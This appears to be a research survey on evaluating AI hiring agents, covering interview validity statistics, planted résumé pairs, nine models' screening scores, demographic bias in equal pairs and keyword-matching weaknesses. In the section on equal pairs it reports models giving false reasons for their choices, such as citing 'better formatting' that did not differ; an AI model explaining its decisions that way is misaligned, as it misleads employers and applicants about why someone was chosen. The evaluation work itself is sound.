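# Testing whether an AI agent hires the right person

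## What a good hiring decision is, and how well human interviewers make one

Personnel selection is how an employer decides which applicants to hire. People used to do all of it, and AI agents now do part of it. An AI agent is a language model that takes actions over many steps, such as posting a job, interviewing applicants and making an offer. To test whether an agent chooses well, a tester needs to know what a good choice is and how well people choose. Industrial psychologists have measured human interviewers for decades and have found them useful, but much less accurate than their confidence suggests.

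### The stages of a hire

A typical hire has five stages. The employer posts an advert. Someone then screens the applications, mostly by reading résumés, to decide whom to interview. Those applicants have one or more interviews. The employer then checks references by contacting former managers or colleagues, and finally makes an offer. Mistakes at the early stages are hard to correct, because a strong applicant rejected at screening never gets an interview.

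AI is most visible in the two middle stages, screening and interviews. *Does AI Beat Humans at Recruiting?* (Chicago Booth Review, 2026) describes an evaluation of machine screening with 70,000 applicants. *Chattbot gör jobbintervjun* (Stenlund, 2026) reports that several American companies have chatbots hold the first interview. Employers initially used the technology mainly for mass recruitment in fields such as retail and manufacturing, but it has since spread to many office jobs below manager level. *AI gets promoted to interviewer status in hiring, report finds* (Tilo, 2026) covers a survey in which most human-resources leaders said they would trust AI to interview applicants, though that trust could be misplaced.

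An agent that runs a hire from start to finish also has to write the advert, check references and make the offer, and it can make mistakes at each of these stages. A vague advert draws the wrong applicants, and an agent that never contacts a referee may hire someone who made up their last job.

### What "hires as a competent interviewer would" can mean

Suppose a small accountancy firm has two finalists, and an experienced manager would pick the one with the duller interview and the better references. An agent could resemble this manager by making the same choices. It could make choices of the same quality, picking different people who do the job equally well. Or it could follow the same procedure, by asking about a two-year gap on a résumé, putting the same questions to both finalists, and phoning the referees before making an offer.

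An agent can easily resemble a hiring manager in one way but not in another. It can follow the manager's procedure exactly and still misread what it has learned. It can skip the references and still choose the better accountant, because most references would have turned out fine anyway. An agent that disagrees with the manager in a third of cases may be worse than the manager, better, or just as good. So a test result means little unless the tester says which kind of resemblance the test was meant to measure.

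A tester can judge the model's choice against one of three yardsticks: a known answer, human judgement or later job performance. A known answer is the choice that counts as correct in a test, fixed before anyone asks the model. The tester gets one by inventing the applications and writing the strengths and flaws into them, so nobody can dispute which candidate is better, at least on paper, but the candidates are not real. Human judgement, the choice a recruiter or a panel made, is available for real candidates, but a model can match recruiters by copying their mistakes. Later job performance is what the employer cares about, but it is hard to measure, takes months or years to observe, and is never observed for the applicants the employer rejected.

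### Four measures of a judge

*Predictive validity* is the correlation between a selection score and later job performance. It runs from −1 to 1, and 0 means the score has no linear relationship with performance. Suppose a firm scores five people 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5 at interview, hires them all, and a year later rates their work 4, 1, 2, 3 and 5, in the same order. The best worker had the highest interview score, but the second best had the lowest. The correlation is 0.4, close to that of good interviews.

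*Reliability* is how closely repeated judgements of the same candidate agree, whether they come from one judge or several. If one interviewer gives four candidates 5, 4, 3 and 2 and a stricter colleague gives them 4, 3, 2 and 1, their scores correlate perfectly. If the colleague gives 3, 5, 2 and 4, the correlation is zero. High reliability doesn't guarantee good judgement, because two interviewers can share a weakness. *Structured interviews* (Huffcutt and Murphy, 2023) gives the example of a tax accountant who excels at the technical work but seems distant, and loses to a livelier candidate who knows less. Two interviewers who both prefer the livelier candidate agree perfectly, but both choose the wrong person. A language model that returns an identical score every time can be wrong in the same way.

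Low reliability limits validity. In classical test theory, a score cannot correlate with anything more strongly than the square root of its reliability. An interview with a reliability of 0.44 can therefore have a validity of at most 0.66, even against an error-free measure of job performance.

The *hit rate* is the share of good candidates who are accepted, and the *false-alarm rate* is the share of bad candidates who are accepted. If 40 of 100 applicants would do the job well, and a judge accepts 30 of them along with 15 of the other 60, the hit rate is 75% and the false-alarm rate is 25%. A third of the people accepted are still bad hires, because bad applicants outnumbered good ones. Neither rate means much alone, since a judge who accepts everyone has a hit rate of 100% but also a false-alarm rate of 100%.

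### How well interviews predict performance

Researchers usually split interviews into two kinds. In a structured interview, the interviewer asks every candidate the same job-related questions and scores their answers on the same scale. In an unstructured interview, the interviewer asks whatever seems worth asking and forms an overall impression.

For more than two decades the standard figures came from a 1998 summary by Schmidt and Hunter, which put validity at 0.51 for structured interviews and 0.38 for unstructured ones. Sackett and colleagues recalculated them in 2022, and *Revisiting the design of selection systems in light of new findings* (Sackett, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) gives the new estimates as 0.42 and 0.19. Even with the lower estimate, structured interviews ranked first, just ahead of job knowledge tests at 0.40 and well ahead of tests of general mental ability at 0.31.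 Later updates lowered the estimate for mental ability to 0.23, raised the one for assessment centres, and left those for interviews unchanged.

The revision concerns a statistical problem called range restriction. If a firm hires only people who interviewed well, it can observe job performance only for them. Their interview scores fall in a narrow range, which weakens the correlation between scores and performance. Researchers therefore scale the observed correlation up to estimate what it would be among all applicants. Sackett and colleagues accept the correction formula but object to how the field had used it. About 80% of the studies in these meta-analyses tested current employees, whom the firm had hired by some other method, so the range of their scores was probably not very narrow. Earlier meta-analyses took correction factors from studies of applicants and applied them to studies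 of current employees too, which inflated the results.

Other specialists dispute this, and some argue that studies of current employees suffer from range restriction too. In *A reply to commentaries on "Revisiting the design of selection systems"*, Sackett, Berry and colleagues (2023) answer that only unusual hiring conditions would produce much range restriction in those studies. They cite an older review of mental ability tests, in which the average validity was 0.34 among current employees, 0.30 among applicants when the employer did not use the test to select, and 0.26 when the employer did. One would expect this pattern if selecting on the test is what narrows the range. In *The need for "Considered Estimation" versus "Conservative Estimation"*, Bobko, Roth and colleagues (2025) object that the 2022 ranking compares corrected values with uncorrected ones, so a gap between two methods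 may come from the correction alone. In *Issues in contrasting conservative and considered estimation*, Sackett, Berry and colleagues (2025) respond that most of these concerns are unrelated to their principle of leaving a figure uncorrected when there is no sound basis for correcting it.

Much of this dispute is irrelevant to setting a standard for an AI agent. It matters a lot for judging whether interviews beat other selection methods, but less for judging how good structured interviews are, which the two sides put at 0.42 and 0.51.

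The variation between settings is a bigger worry. The 0.42 is an average, and the middle 80% of the estimated distribution runs from 0.18 to 0.66, so structured interviews range from excellent to barely useful. Huffcutt and Murphy offer several reasons. There are as many as 18 ways to add structure to an interview, the average interview uses six of them, and different studies use different ones. Some interviewers rate each answer as it comes, while others wait until the end. Question wording matters too, since "tell me about an angry client" leads one candidate to describe a typical day and another to describe a personal best. Speaking ability also counts for a lot in any interview but for little in many jobs. This last reason seems especially relevant to AI interviewers that work from what a candidate says or types, since fluent prose is now easy to produce.

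Interviews did worse in a newer meta-analysis by Wingate and colleagues, which covered more than 30,000 people. They explained about 9% of the variance in job performance, according to Recruiting News Network's *Are job interviews failing us* (2024). The share of variance is the square of the correlation, so this corresponds to a validity of about 0.30. A validity of 0.42 would explain roughly 18%.

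Validity also doesn't measure fairness, since two methods can predict performance about equally well and still differ in whom they turn away. In figures compiled by Sackett and colleagues, Black and White candidates' average scores differ by 0.23 standard deviations in structured interviews, 0.32 in unstructured ones and 0.79 on tests of mental ability. Dropping the ability test from a set of six selection methods removes the component with the largest gap and lowers validity only from 0.61 to 0.56. A test of an AI agent therefore has to assess fairness separately from accuracy.

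### How far two interviewers agree

In a review of interview research, Judge, Higgins and Cable cite a 1995 meta-analysis by Conway, Jako and Goodman that found an average reliability of 0.59 for highly structured individual interviews and 0.37 for unstructured ones. They also report that, according to surveys, employers are much more likely to use unstructured interviews.

*Employment Interview Reliability* (Huffcutt, Culbertson and Weyhrauch, 2013), a later meta-analysis of 125 reliability figures covering 32,428 people, found a reliability of 0.74 when interviewers sat on the same panel and 0.44 when they met the candidate separately. Panel members hear the same answers on the same day, so they can differ only in how they judge them. Separate interviewers also hear different answers, for example if the candidate slept badly before one of the meetings. The 0.44 includes all of these sources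 of error, so it is the better estimate of how closely ratings would agree if an employer repeated the whole interview with a different interviewer. Highly structured interviews held separately were less reliable than the researchers had expected.

An AI interviewer might have an advantage in consistency. Chicago Booth Review's *AI Job Interviews Lead to Better Outcomes* (2026) suggests that staying the same across many conversations may help AI find the right applicants. But consistency cannot remove the error that comes from candidates having good and bad days.

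### What a validity of 0.42 amounts to

Correlations are hard to picture, and *Interpreting the magnitude of predictor effect sizes* (Highhouse and Brooks, 2023) calls for more sensible benchmarks for judging them. One remedy is to convert the correlation into the probability that, of two applicants chosen at random, the one with the higher interview score turns out to be the better worker.

Dunlap (1994), in *Generalizing the Common Language Effect Size Indicator to Bivariate Normal Correlations*, worked this out for the case where scores and performance jointly follow a normal distribution, the familiar bell curve. With r for the correlation, the probability is

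1/2 + arcsin(r)/π

Let X be the difference between the two applicants' interview scores, rescaled to have a standard deviation of 1. The difference in their performance, rescaled likewise, equals r·X + √(1 − r²)·Z, where Z is everything the interview didn't measure and is independent of X. If we plot X and Z as a point on a plane, the point is equally likely to lie in any direction from the centre, because X and Z are independent and normal with the same standard deviation. The interview ranks the pair wrongly when X and the performance difference have opposite signs, which happens in a fraction arccos(r)/π of directions. Subtracting that fraction from 1 gives the formula.

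Wuensch (2015), in *CL: The Common Language Effect Size Statistic*, illustrates the statistic with the heights of fathers and sons, which correlate at 0.40. If Joe is taller than Sam, there is a 63% chance that Joe's son is taller than Sam's son. A structured interview, with r = 0.42, is about as informative about which of two candidates will do the job better. The arcsine of 0.42 is 0.433, dividing by π gives 0.138, and adding 0.5 gives 0.638. Choosing the candidate who interviews better is therefore right about 64% of the time, compared with 50% for a coin flip.

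| Interview and estimate | Validity | Chance of ranking two random applicants correctly |
|---|---|---|
| Structured, 1998 estimate | 0.51 | 67% |
| Structured, 2022 estimate | 0.42 | 64% |
| Structured, low end of the 80% range | 0.18 | 56% |
| Structured, high end of the 80% range | 0.66 | 73% |
| Unstructured, 1998 estimate | 0.38 | 62% |
| Unstructured, 2022 estimate | 0.19 | 56% |

On this measure, the two sides of the dispute over range restriction set the bar for structured interviews three percentage points apart, while weak and strong structured interviews differ by about seventeen.

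The same formula also shows how often two interviewers agree. Interviewers who see candidates separately have a reliability of 0.44, which means they put a random pair of candidates in the same order about 64.5% of the time. For members of one panel, the figure is 76.5%. An AI model that disagrees with a recruiter on a third of such pairs therefore disagrees about as often as a second recruiter who saw the candidates separately would.

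It also links validity to hits and false alarms. Suppose half of applicants are good, meaning above average in performance, and the employer accepts everyone with an above-average interview score. With a validity of 0.42, the employer accepts 64% of the good applicants (the hit rate) and 36% of the others (the false-alarm rate).

Interviews are still useful, especially when there are many applicants to choose from. An employer who gives ten random applicants a structured interview with a validity of 0.42 and hires the top scorer can expect a worker about 0.65 standard deviations above the average applicant, or better than roughly 74% of the pool. With an unstructured interview, which has a validity of 0.19, the expected gain falls to about 0.29 standard deviations.

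### Why 64% is not the score to beat on invented résumés

Even if a model picked the better of two invented résumés 90% of the time, that would not show it beats human interviewers, mostly because their 64% comes from a different task.

The largest difference is probably the gap between the candidates. The 64% averages over random pairs, many of which are nearly tied, whereas a tester who invents two résumés usually makes one clearly better. A human interviewer with the same validity of 0.42 ranks two applicants correctly about 57% of the time when their true job performance differs by half a standard deviation. This rises to 74% at two standard deviations and 84% at three, though the interviewer is no better. A correct-choice rate, the share of unequal pairs in which the judge picks the better-qualified candidate, therefore can't be interpreted without knowing how difficult the pairs were.

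Invented résumés also differ from real hiring because everything that makes one candidate better is on the page. The tester put it there, so a perfect reader would score 100%. Real performance depends partly on things that happen after the hire, such as a good or bad manager, an illness, or a project that collapses, so nobody could predict it perfectly from an interview.

The two tests also define "better" differently. A tester might give one applicant more years of experience and label that applicant the stronger one. In the 2022 estimates, though, years of job experience correlate with performance at only 0.07. A model that reliably picks the more experienced applicant would score very well on such a test, but by Dunlap's formula it would pick the better performer from a random pair only 52% of the time.

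The 64% is an imperfect measure of human skill because most of the evidence behind it uses supervisors' ratings as the record of performance. Sackett and colleagues grant that these ratings may be a deficient measure of performance. *Selection tests work better than we think they do* (2023) argues that actual performance accounts for only a small part of the variation in ratings, so even the best predictors seem poor when judged against them. If so, 0.42 understates how well interviewers predict performance. The figure could instead be too high if supervisors and interviewers both favor the same charming people. The 0.42 also includes a correction for unreliable ratings, for which Sackett and colleagues generally assumed a reliability of 0.60. Removing only that correction gives a correlation of about 0.33 with the ratings themselves, which corresponds to ranking a pair correctly between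 60% and 61% of the time. A tester who checks an AI agent against raw supervisor ratings should use this lower benchmark.

A fair comparison gives people and models the same candidates and information, and judges their choices by the same standard. If a test uses invented résumés, experienced recruiters need to choose between them too. With real applicants, people and models both assess the same candidates, and the researchers then wait to see how well those hired do in the job.

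## Planted résumés in which one candidate is better by construction

The easiest way to know which of two candidates is better is to copy a résumé and delete something relevant to the job from the copy. In *Measuring Validity in LLM-based Resume Screening*, Castleman, Shen and colleagues (2026) turned this idea into a test that employers can run on their own job adverts, and tried it on nine language models.

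Earlier researchers mostly scored models against recruiters' ratings or past hiring decisions, which can be wrong. Models may also have seen public collections of résumés in training. Invented applications, or planted profiles, avoid both problems, and the tester can write new ones whenever a new model comes out.

### How to build the pairs

Castleman and colleagues build their pairs in five steps.

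1. A language model reads a job advert and lists the required and the preferred qualifications.
2. It writes a base résumé that has all the required qualifications and no others.
3. It makes a weaker version by removing k required qualifications, drawn at random, and a stronger version by adding k preferred ones. Here k is 1, 2 or 3.
4. It makes an equal version by rewording the base résumé without changing the qualifications.
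5. The tester shows two versions to the model under test, in random order in case the model favours whichever comes first.

The model is prompted to give a sentence or two of reasons and then answer "first", "second" or, if the two candidates are equally qualified, "abstain".

Two axioms fix the known answers. Let R(a) be the set of job-relevant qualifications that candidate a has.

- *Strict preference:* if a has every relevant qualification that b has, and at least one more, then a is better. In symbols, R(a) ⊃ R(b) implies a ≻ b.
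- *Indifference:* if a and b have the same relevant qualifications, neither is better. In symbols, R(a) = R(b) implies a ∼ b.

Names, hobbies and turns of phrase should therefore make no difference. The scores follow directly:

correct-choice rate = (unequal pairs where the model picks the better candidate) ÷ (all unequal pairs)

abstention rate on equal pairs = (equal pairs where the model abstains) ÷ (all equal pairs)

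Castleman and colleagues call the score on unequal pairs criterion validity and the score on equal pairs discriminant validity. A tester needs both, because a model that always abstains gets 100% on equal pairs and 0% on unequal ones. Neither score measures predictive validity, since none of the candidates ever does the job.

A tester can use an absolute standard for screening tools that rate applicants one at a time. *Can AI Judge You?* (2026) assumes that a résumé with every required qualification should at least make the shortlist. The researchers wrote 210 résumés for 14 Indian jobs in fields such as law, medicine and education, again by adding or removing qualifications. They gave each résumé to each of four models 20 times, because a model can give different answers to identical requests.

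### A pair for a shop job

Suppose a garden centre wants a shop assistant. The advert requires till experience, experience of cashing up at closing time, and free Saturdays. The manager would also like someone who has ordered stock.

The base résumé lists two years on the till at a hardware shop, cashing up at closing time, and availability on Saturdays. To make the weaker version with k = 1, the tester picks one requirement at random, say cashing up, and replaces it with "kept the counter tidy". The filler keeps the two résumés about the same length, so the model can't just pick the longer one. The stronger version adds "ordered stock from two suppliers". The equal version has the same facts in different words, such as "end-of-day cash count" for cashing up.

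The model should prefer the stronger version to the base, and either of those to the weaker version. Suppose it gets both comparisons with the weaker version right but abstains between the stronger version and the base. Its correct-choice rate is 2 out of 3. If it then prefers the reworded copy to the original because it "reads better", its abstention rate on equal pairs is 0 out of 1.

Now suppose one applicant can cash up but has never ordered stock, and another has ordered stock but never cashed up. Neither applicant has all the other's qualifications, so the axioms don't determine which applicant is better, though the manager may well have a firm opinion.

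### What nine models scored

Castleman and colleagues took 186 adverts for 25 job titles, mostly in software and sales, from the job board of Greenhouse, a recruitment software company. Two models, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4, wrote the résumés, in case a model rates its own writing more highly. The full set had 6,809 résumé pairs, 2,361 unequal and 4,448 equal.

The ranges below run from the score on Claude-written résumés to the score on Gemini-written ones. The last column covers software-engineering jobs only.

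| Model | Correct choices, k = 1 | k = 2 | k = 3 | Share of errors that were abstentions | Abstained on equal pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 87–93% | 97–99% | 99% | 93% | 95% |
| GPT-5 | 83–90% | 93–98% | 98–99% | 90% | 98% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 82–88% | 94–96% | 98% | 94% | 99% |
| Gemma 3 12B | 74–82% | 93–97% | 96–99% | 88% | 37% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 73–84% | 90–96% | 95–99% | 84% | 75% |
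| DeepSeek 3.1 | 66–73% | 84–93% | 91–95% | 94% | 90% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 64–67% | 74–77% | 73–81% | 35% | 18% |
| GPT-4o mini | 50–59% | 74–90% | 86–97% | 93% | 72% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 44–50% | 66–77% | 76–88% | 94% | 96% |

When the candidates differed by three qualifications, the best models almost always chose the right one. Choosing was much harder when the candidates differed by only one qualification, and Castleman and colleagues suspect that such small differences are common in competitive hiring. Every model, including Claude, did at least as well on the résumés written by Gemini as on those written by Claude, so Claude gained no advantage in this test from having written half of them.

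Even a fairly low error rate matters when there are many applicants. Suppose an agent picks one of eight people by knockout, so the best candidate has to win three comparisons. If each comparison is right 90% of the time and the errors are independent, the best candidate wins 73% of the time. At 99% per comparison, this rises to 97%.

The results also depend on the wording of the prompt. Castleman and colleagues tried three prompts with the same meaning, and the scores changed little on average. But on software jobs, Gemma's correct-choice rate was 96% with the original prompt and 69% with a version reworded by a person. Its abstention rate on equal pairs rose from 37% to 89%. Employers should test a model with the exact prompt they will use.

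Most models chose correctly less often in other tests. For nurse practitioner jobs, the correct-choice rate was 6 points lower on average than for software jobs. The researchers also took real software engineers' résumés from a Reddit forum, added any missing requirements, and built pairs from them in the usual way. The average fell by 9 points. Claude Sonnet 4 dropped only from 97% to 92%, but Llama 3.3 70B dropped from 72% to 43%. Real résumés contain a lot that is irrelevant to the advert, which probably makes one missing skill harder to notice. Castleman and colleagues consider their main scores optimistic for real hiring.

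### Is abstaining a mistake?

For eight of the nine models, most errors on unequal pairs were abstentions. The correct-choice rate penalizes an abstention as much as picking the weaker candidate, so it can rank models in the wrong order.

Averaged over the six conditions in the table, Llama 3.1 8B picked the better candidate in 73% of pairs, picked the weaker one in roughly 18%, and abstained in the rest. The larger Llama 3.3 70B abstained more often, picking the better candidate in only 67% of pairs and the weaker one in about 2%. When they did choose, the smaller model was right about 80% of the time and the larger one about 97%. If the employer settled every abstention by tossing a coin, the better candidate would be hired 82% of the time with the larger model and 77% with the smaller one.

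If a recruiter reviews the tied candidates, an abstention adds a few minutes of work. But an agent that runs the whole hire has nobody to pass the decision to, so it needs another way to break ties. Castleman and colleagues argue that models should lean towards abstaining when the stakes are high, because a wrong choice shuts out a qualified person. A tester should at least report wrong choices and abstentions separately.

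Some of the abstentions may not be mistakes. In one of the paper's examples, the added qualification was a degree in a technical field "or equivalent practical experience". One résumé listed a computer science degree and the other listed no education, and seven of eight models abstained. The test counts all seven as wrong, but a recruiter could reasonably call the two candidates equal because the advert allows experience in place of a degree. In another example, the stronger candidate's summary had an extra sentence about "technical curiosity and passion", which many recruiters would ignore, and six of nine models abstained.

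Résumés written by models can also break the rule that the stronger candidate has everything the weaker one has. The prompt calls for both versions to be about the same length, so when the model adds something, it may also cut something. In a sample pair from the paper, for a product manager job, the stronger version gains a computer science degree and experience with automation but loses a line about managing service agreements and project budgets. If the job involves budgets, neither candidate is clearly better.

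To check for such errors, the researchers read 54 unequal pairs and 26 reworded ones, removed four with minor faults, and dropped pairs whose texts differed by fewer than 120 characters. These corrections changed no model's score by more than 3 points. Faults that this kind of check misses would matter most for high scores. If 3% of the known answers are wrong, nobody can tell a model that scores 97% from a perfect one.

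### Equal candidates, and who gets picked

In the equal pairs, each résumé also carried a sign of the candidate's race and gender. In half of them this was just a name, and in the other half it was an award or a role in an organisation, such as "Chair, Black Women in Computer Science Initiative" or "Chair, European Computer Science Society". The correct answer was always to abstain.

Most models abstained less than 90% of the time, and they abstained less often when the résumés had awards and organisations than when they had only names. Some of their explanations were false. A model would acknowledge that the candidates were equally qualified, then choose one for "better formatting" when the formatting was much the same. Abstention rates also varied by job. GPT-5 abstained on 98% of equal pairs for software engineers but only 84% for nurse practitioners.

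When models chose a candidate, they tended to pick women over men and Black candidates over White ones. When résumés listed awards and organisations, models wrongly preferred White men in 14% of cases, compared with 22% to 25% for White women, Black men and Black women. When Castleman and colleagues removed the option to abstain, models again chose White men least often, although GPT-5 showed almost no difference between groups. The gap was large for some models. Given two equally qualified nurse practitioners of different races, GPT-4o mini picked the Black candidate 42% of the time and the White candidate 21%, and abstained on the rest. Gemini 2.5 Pro picked each candidate 1% of the time.

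The paper's appendix reports the opposite for software engineers, with White candidates ahead of Black ones. But the software figures in its race table are identical to those in its gender table, so this is probably a copying error.

Castleman and colleagues suggest that developers may have overcorrected for earlier bias against women and Black applicants. The models might also have been reacting to odd résumé items, such as an award from the "European Men's Professional Association." With names alone, the rates for the four groups ranged only from 10% to 12%, which fits this second explanation but doesn't rule out overcorrection. On unequal pairs, the researchers found that the models overrated candidates of every group at similar rates.

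### Newer models on similar material

Newer models have replaced most of these nine, and they seem to handle the clear cases well. In *When Hiring Becomes Agent-Mediated*, Gao and Jiang (2026) wrote three résumés for each of 200 job adverts: a strong one with most of the required skills, a borderline one with some of them, and a weak one from an unrelated field. In a single request, GPT-5.5 passed 192 of the 200 strong résumés (96%) and Claude Opus 4.7 passed 189 (94.5%). Neither passed any of the weak ones.

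The borderline résumés were harder. GPT-5.5 passed 8 of them and Opus 4.7 passed 15. Gao and Jiang then had one copy of the model argue for the candidate and a second copy question the first on the employer's behalf. Neither copy had new facts about the applicant, yet GPT-5.5 now passed 50 borderline résumés and Opus 4.7 passed 29.

The two procedures also favoured different people. Gao and Jiang lowered the pass mark for single requests until both procedures passed about the same number of borderline résumés. Over three runs, GPT-5.5 consistently passed 43 applicants by single request and 36 by discussion, but only 24 applicants were in both groups. Nobody can say which procedure chose better, because there is no known right decision for a borderline résumé. Gao and Jiang don't treat even their strong and weak labels as proof of who is qualified. GPT-5.5 also wrote all the résumés, which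 may have made them easier for it to judge.

### Could a word counter pass?

A more basic weakness of tests with planted résumés is that a program may do well by matching words, without any judgement, because the tester writes each qualification into the résumé, often in words close to the advert's.

Chen and Xiao (2026), in *Competence-Preserving Resume Perturbations Expose Presentation Sensitivity in LLM Screening*, invented 102 candidates for 17 occupations, at three levels of competence. To check their test, they also wrote a program that scored candidates by counting phrases from the job requirements and adding in years of experience. It ranked every pair of unequal candidates correctly, while the best language model they tried, Llama 3.1 8B, got 78% of them right. The program works only because the researchers kept the key phrases intact, so it is no better than the model at hiring.

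Chen and Xiao also rewrote each résumé in four ways without changing the facts: they padded it, turned bullet points into paragraphs, polished the prose, or scrambled the layout as a bad file conversion might. Llama 3.1 8B changed its verdict on 30% of pairs when the presentation changed, and Mistral 7B did so on 41%. Some of these reversals are harmless, because about a fifth of the pairs matched two candidates of the same level, where a tiny change in score is enough to reverse the order. All the models were small and fairly old, so current ones may be more consistent. But the check takes little work, and a correct-choice rate based on one version of each résumé would not reveal these reversals.

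Webster (2025), in *Fairness Is Not Enough*, tested for word matching more directly. The study audited 13 model versions on eight platforms, including ChatGPT, Gemini, Claude and Grok, all free to the public. Webster told each model to act as a veteran recruiter and rate résumés from 1 to 100. Part of the audit looked for bias by changing only the names on the résumés, and the rest tested whether the models could judge candidates at all.

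Webster used three nameless résumés, each written for a different job: finance director, human-resources manager, and senior vice president for fraud. Every model rated each résumé for all three jobs. For the human-resources job, ChatGPT's fast version gave the matching résumé 83, the fraud résumé 61, and the finance résumé 24. Grok's fast version gave the same three résumés 92, 92, and 89.

Next, two people with careers in restaurants and cafés applied to be finance director. One résumé was honest and well written. The other used finance jargon absurdly, for example by saying that the applicant had overheard customers discuss working capital. The fast versions of ChatGPT and Gemini gave both résumés 10. Grok gave the honest one 15 and the absurd one 92, and its explanation praised the applicant's exposure to finance executives. The slow version of Le Chat, from the French company Mistral,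 gave the honest one 10 and the absurd one 89.5.

Grok had looked like one of the least biased models in the part of the audit that varied the names. Webster argues that this was an "Illusion of Neutrality", because Grok gave nearly everyone the same score. This reasoning is sound, since a tool that gives every applicant 92 will pass any test for racial or gender bias but is useless for hiring. A bias test therefore means little unless the same tool is also tested for competence.

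In this audit, the illusion of fairness is mostly limited to Grok, so the results don't show that incompetent models generally look fair. Even Grok could tell that a waiter with an honest résumé was not a finance director. Le Chat's slow version was also fooled by the jargon, yet it rated the fraud résumé about 4 to 6 points lower with a man's or woman's name than with no name. ChatGPT's fast version was the best at telling matching from mismatched résumés, and its scores for the finance and human-resources jobs barely changed with the name.

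Webster's ranking of the models also depends on the measure of competence used, which is the share of variation in scores that comes from whether the résumé matched the job. By that measure Claude's fast version came well below ChatGPT's, even though its average gap between matching and mismatched résumés was wider, at 51 points against 41. Webster also confirmed the quality of the three original résumés by asking ChatGPT-4o to score them, so one of the audited platforms helped set the standard. The jargon test doesn't rely on a model's judgment, because people can tell for themselves that a waiter who overhears bankers isn't a finance director. An employer can run it on a new tool in a few minutes.

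### Qualifications that matter more than others

Castleman and colleagues treat all relevant qualifications as equally important. Because the test draws them at random, k = 1 can mean that a nurse has no licence or that a salesperson doesn't mention a passion for technology. If a model gets 10% of these pairs wrong, we can't tell from that figure whether it is overlooking missing licences or only trivial differences.

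In the paper, models were right 85% of the time when the difference was an educational credential and 81% when it was a soft skill such as curiosity. Where the difference appeared mattered more. Models were right 83% of the time when it was in the body of the résumé, but 66% when it was only in the opening summary. Because overlooking one nursing licence is worse than overlooking many mentions of enthusiasm, a tester could also list every essential requirement that a model missed.

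Models don't weigh qualifications equally. *Evaluating LLM Behavior in Hiring* (2026) estimates how much each candidate attribute affected Gemini 2.0's scores. A weighted sum of the attributes explained 90% of the variation. Too little experience lowered a candidate's score by 2.25 points, the largest penalty, while more experience than the job required raised it by only 0.07. That looks sensible for many jobs. It also suggests that a model may find it much easier to pick the better candidate when the other résumé lacks a required qualification than when the better one has an extra qualification, so a tester should report the two kinds of pairs separately.

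The strict preference axiom is also questionable, because it holds only if extra qualifications never count against an applicant. The manager of the garden centre may reject someone who has run a large shop, expecting them to leave by spring.

### Trade-offs

The axioms rank two candidates only if one has everything the other has, and among real applicants this is rare. Suppose a job has n relevant qualifications and each applicant has each of them with probability 1/2, independently. For any one qualification, the chance that the first applicant has it and the second doesn't is 1/4. So the chance that the second applicant has everything the first has is (3/4)ⁿ. Doubling this to cover both directions, and subtracting the cases where the two are identical, which would otherwise count twice, gives the probability that the axioms apply:

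2 × (3/4)ⁿ − (1/2)ⁿ

The axioms can rank 44% of pairs of applicants when there are five qualifications, and 11% when there are ten. These figures would be higher for real qualifications, which tend to go together, but a recruiter still spends much of the time on pairs the axioms can't rank. For example, one applicant has the experience and the other has the references, or one is better at the work and the other can start sooner.

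A tester can build trade-offs into the planted résumés, but then someone has to decide which candidate is better. That could be the manager who will work with the new hire, or several experienced recruiters, whose disagreements show how open the question is. Either way, the right answer depends on human judgement, so the test loses the main advantage of building the pairs, which is that one candidate is better by construction.

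Castleman and colleagues call a good score necessary but not sufficient for real-world validity. A model that keeps choosing a candidate with strictly fewer of the relevant skills shouldn't be screening anyone, but never making that mistake only shows that it can handle the easy cases. The researchers also didn't have recruiters judge the same pairs for comparison.

### From planted pairs to real ones

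The gap between planted and real applicants can be very large. *EHR-Bench* (Yang, Xu and colleagues, 2026) gave twelve recent models, including Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, two sets of Chinese résumés and jobs, and asked whether each person fitted the job. Recruitment experts supplied the answers for 486 pairs that the researchers had constructed. The answers for another 900 pairs came from records of real people's behaviour, such as whether a match had satisfied those involved.

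Yang and colleagues scored the models by balanced accuracy, the average of the share of good matches accepted and the share of bad matches rejected. Guessing gets 50%. With the same instructions, the models scored between 84% and 95% on the constructed pairs but only between 52% and 57% on the real ones.

The poor results may be partly due to the recorded answers, not just the models. A simple statistical model that Yang and colleagues trained on the real records scored about 63% when given only the job, and at most 54% when given only the résumé. So the recorded answers depended partly on the job, regardless of who applied. Résumés that shared more words with the job description were, if anything, worse matches. People also accept or reject a match for many reasons that appear in neither document, such as pay, distance or a rival offer, and no reader could predict those from the documents.

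The constructed résumés were also easier for the models to classify. In a separate task that involved sorting people into occupations, the models scored between 85% and 99% on résumés written by models, and between 38% and 45% on real public profiles. The typical real profile was 219 characters long, against 979 for the invented ones. A model that writes test résumés from a list of qualifications rarely leaves things out, as real applicants do.

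Yang and colleagues also tested five of the models on a private recruitment dataset. The best scored 66% at judging fit, while the recruitment system already in use scored 74%.

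## Matched résumés that differ only in an irrelevant trait

A correspondence test shows whether a model ignores an irrelevant difference between two applications, unlike a planted pair, where the difference matters. The tester makes two copies of one application and changes a single signal, usually the name, so that one copy seems to come from a woman and the other from a man. If the model selects one version more often over many applications, the signal caused the gap, because nothing else differs.

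The usual measure is the difference between two selection rates. A group's selection rate is the share of its applicants whom the judge chooses. If a model invites 60 of 100 applicants to interview when their résumés carry women's names, and 55 of the same 100 when they carry men's names, the gap is five percentage points.

Social scientists have tested employers in this way for decades. In the best-known experiment, reported in *Are Emily and Greg More Employable than Lakisha and Jamal?* (2004), Marianne Bertrand and Sendhil Mullainathan answered real job adverts with invented résumés, randomly gave each one a typically White or typically Black name, and counted how many employers got in touch. Wang, Shen and Thaler (2026), in *AI Alignment Amplifies the Role of Race, Gender, and Disability*, take their human benchmark from a summary of 169 such experiments. In these experiments, employers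 gave Black applicants 32% fewer positive responses than equally qualified White ones, disabled applicants 41% fewer than others, and women 4% more than men.

### Running the test on a language model

The test is easier to run on a model than on an employer. An employer who received the same résumé under two names would get suspicious, but a model has no memory of the previous request, so the tester can show it every version of every application.

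The tester can have the model score each application separately, or show it two and make it choose. In *Auditing the Use of Language Models to Guide Hiring Decisions*, Gaebler, Goel and colleagues had models score real applications separately. They used a public records request to obtain applications for teaching jobs in a large Texas school district, and kept the 801 that had both a résumé and a video interview. They transcribed the interviews and made eight versions of each application, one for every combination of four races and two genders, changing names, titles and pronouns to match. Because a college can also hint at race, they replaced each applicant's college with one of three comparable Texas universities, chosen at random.

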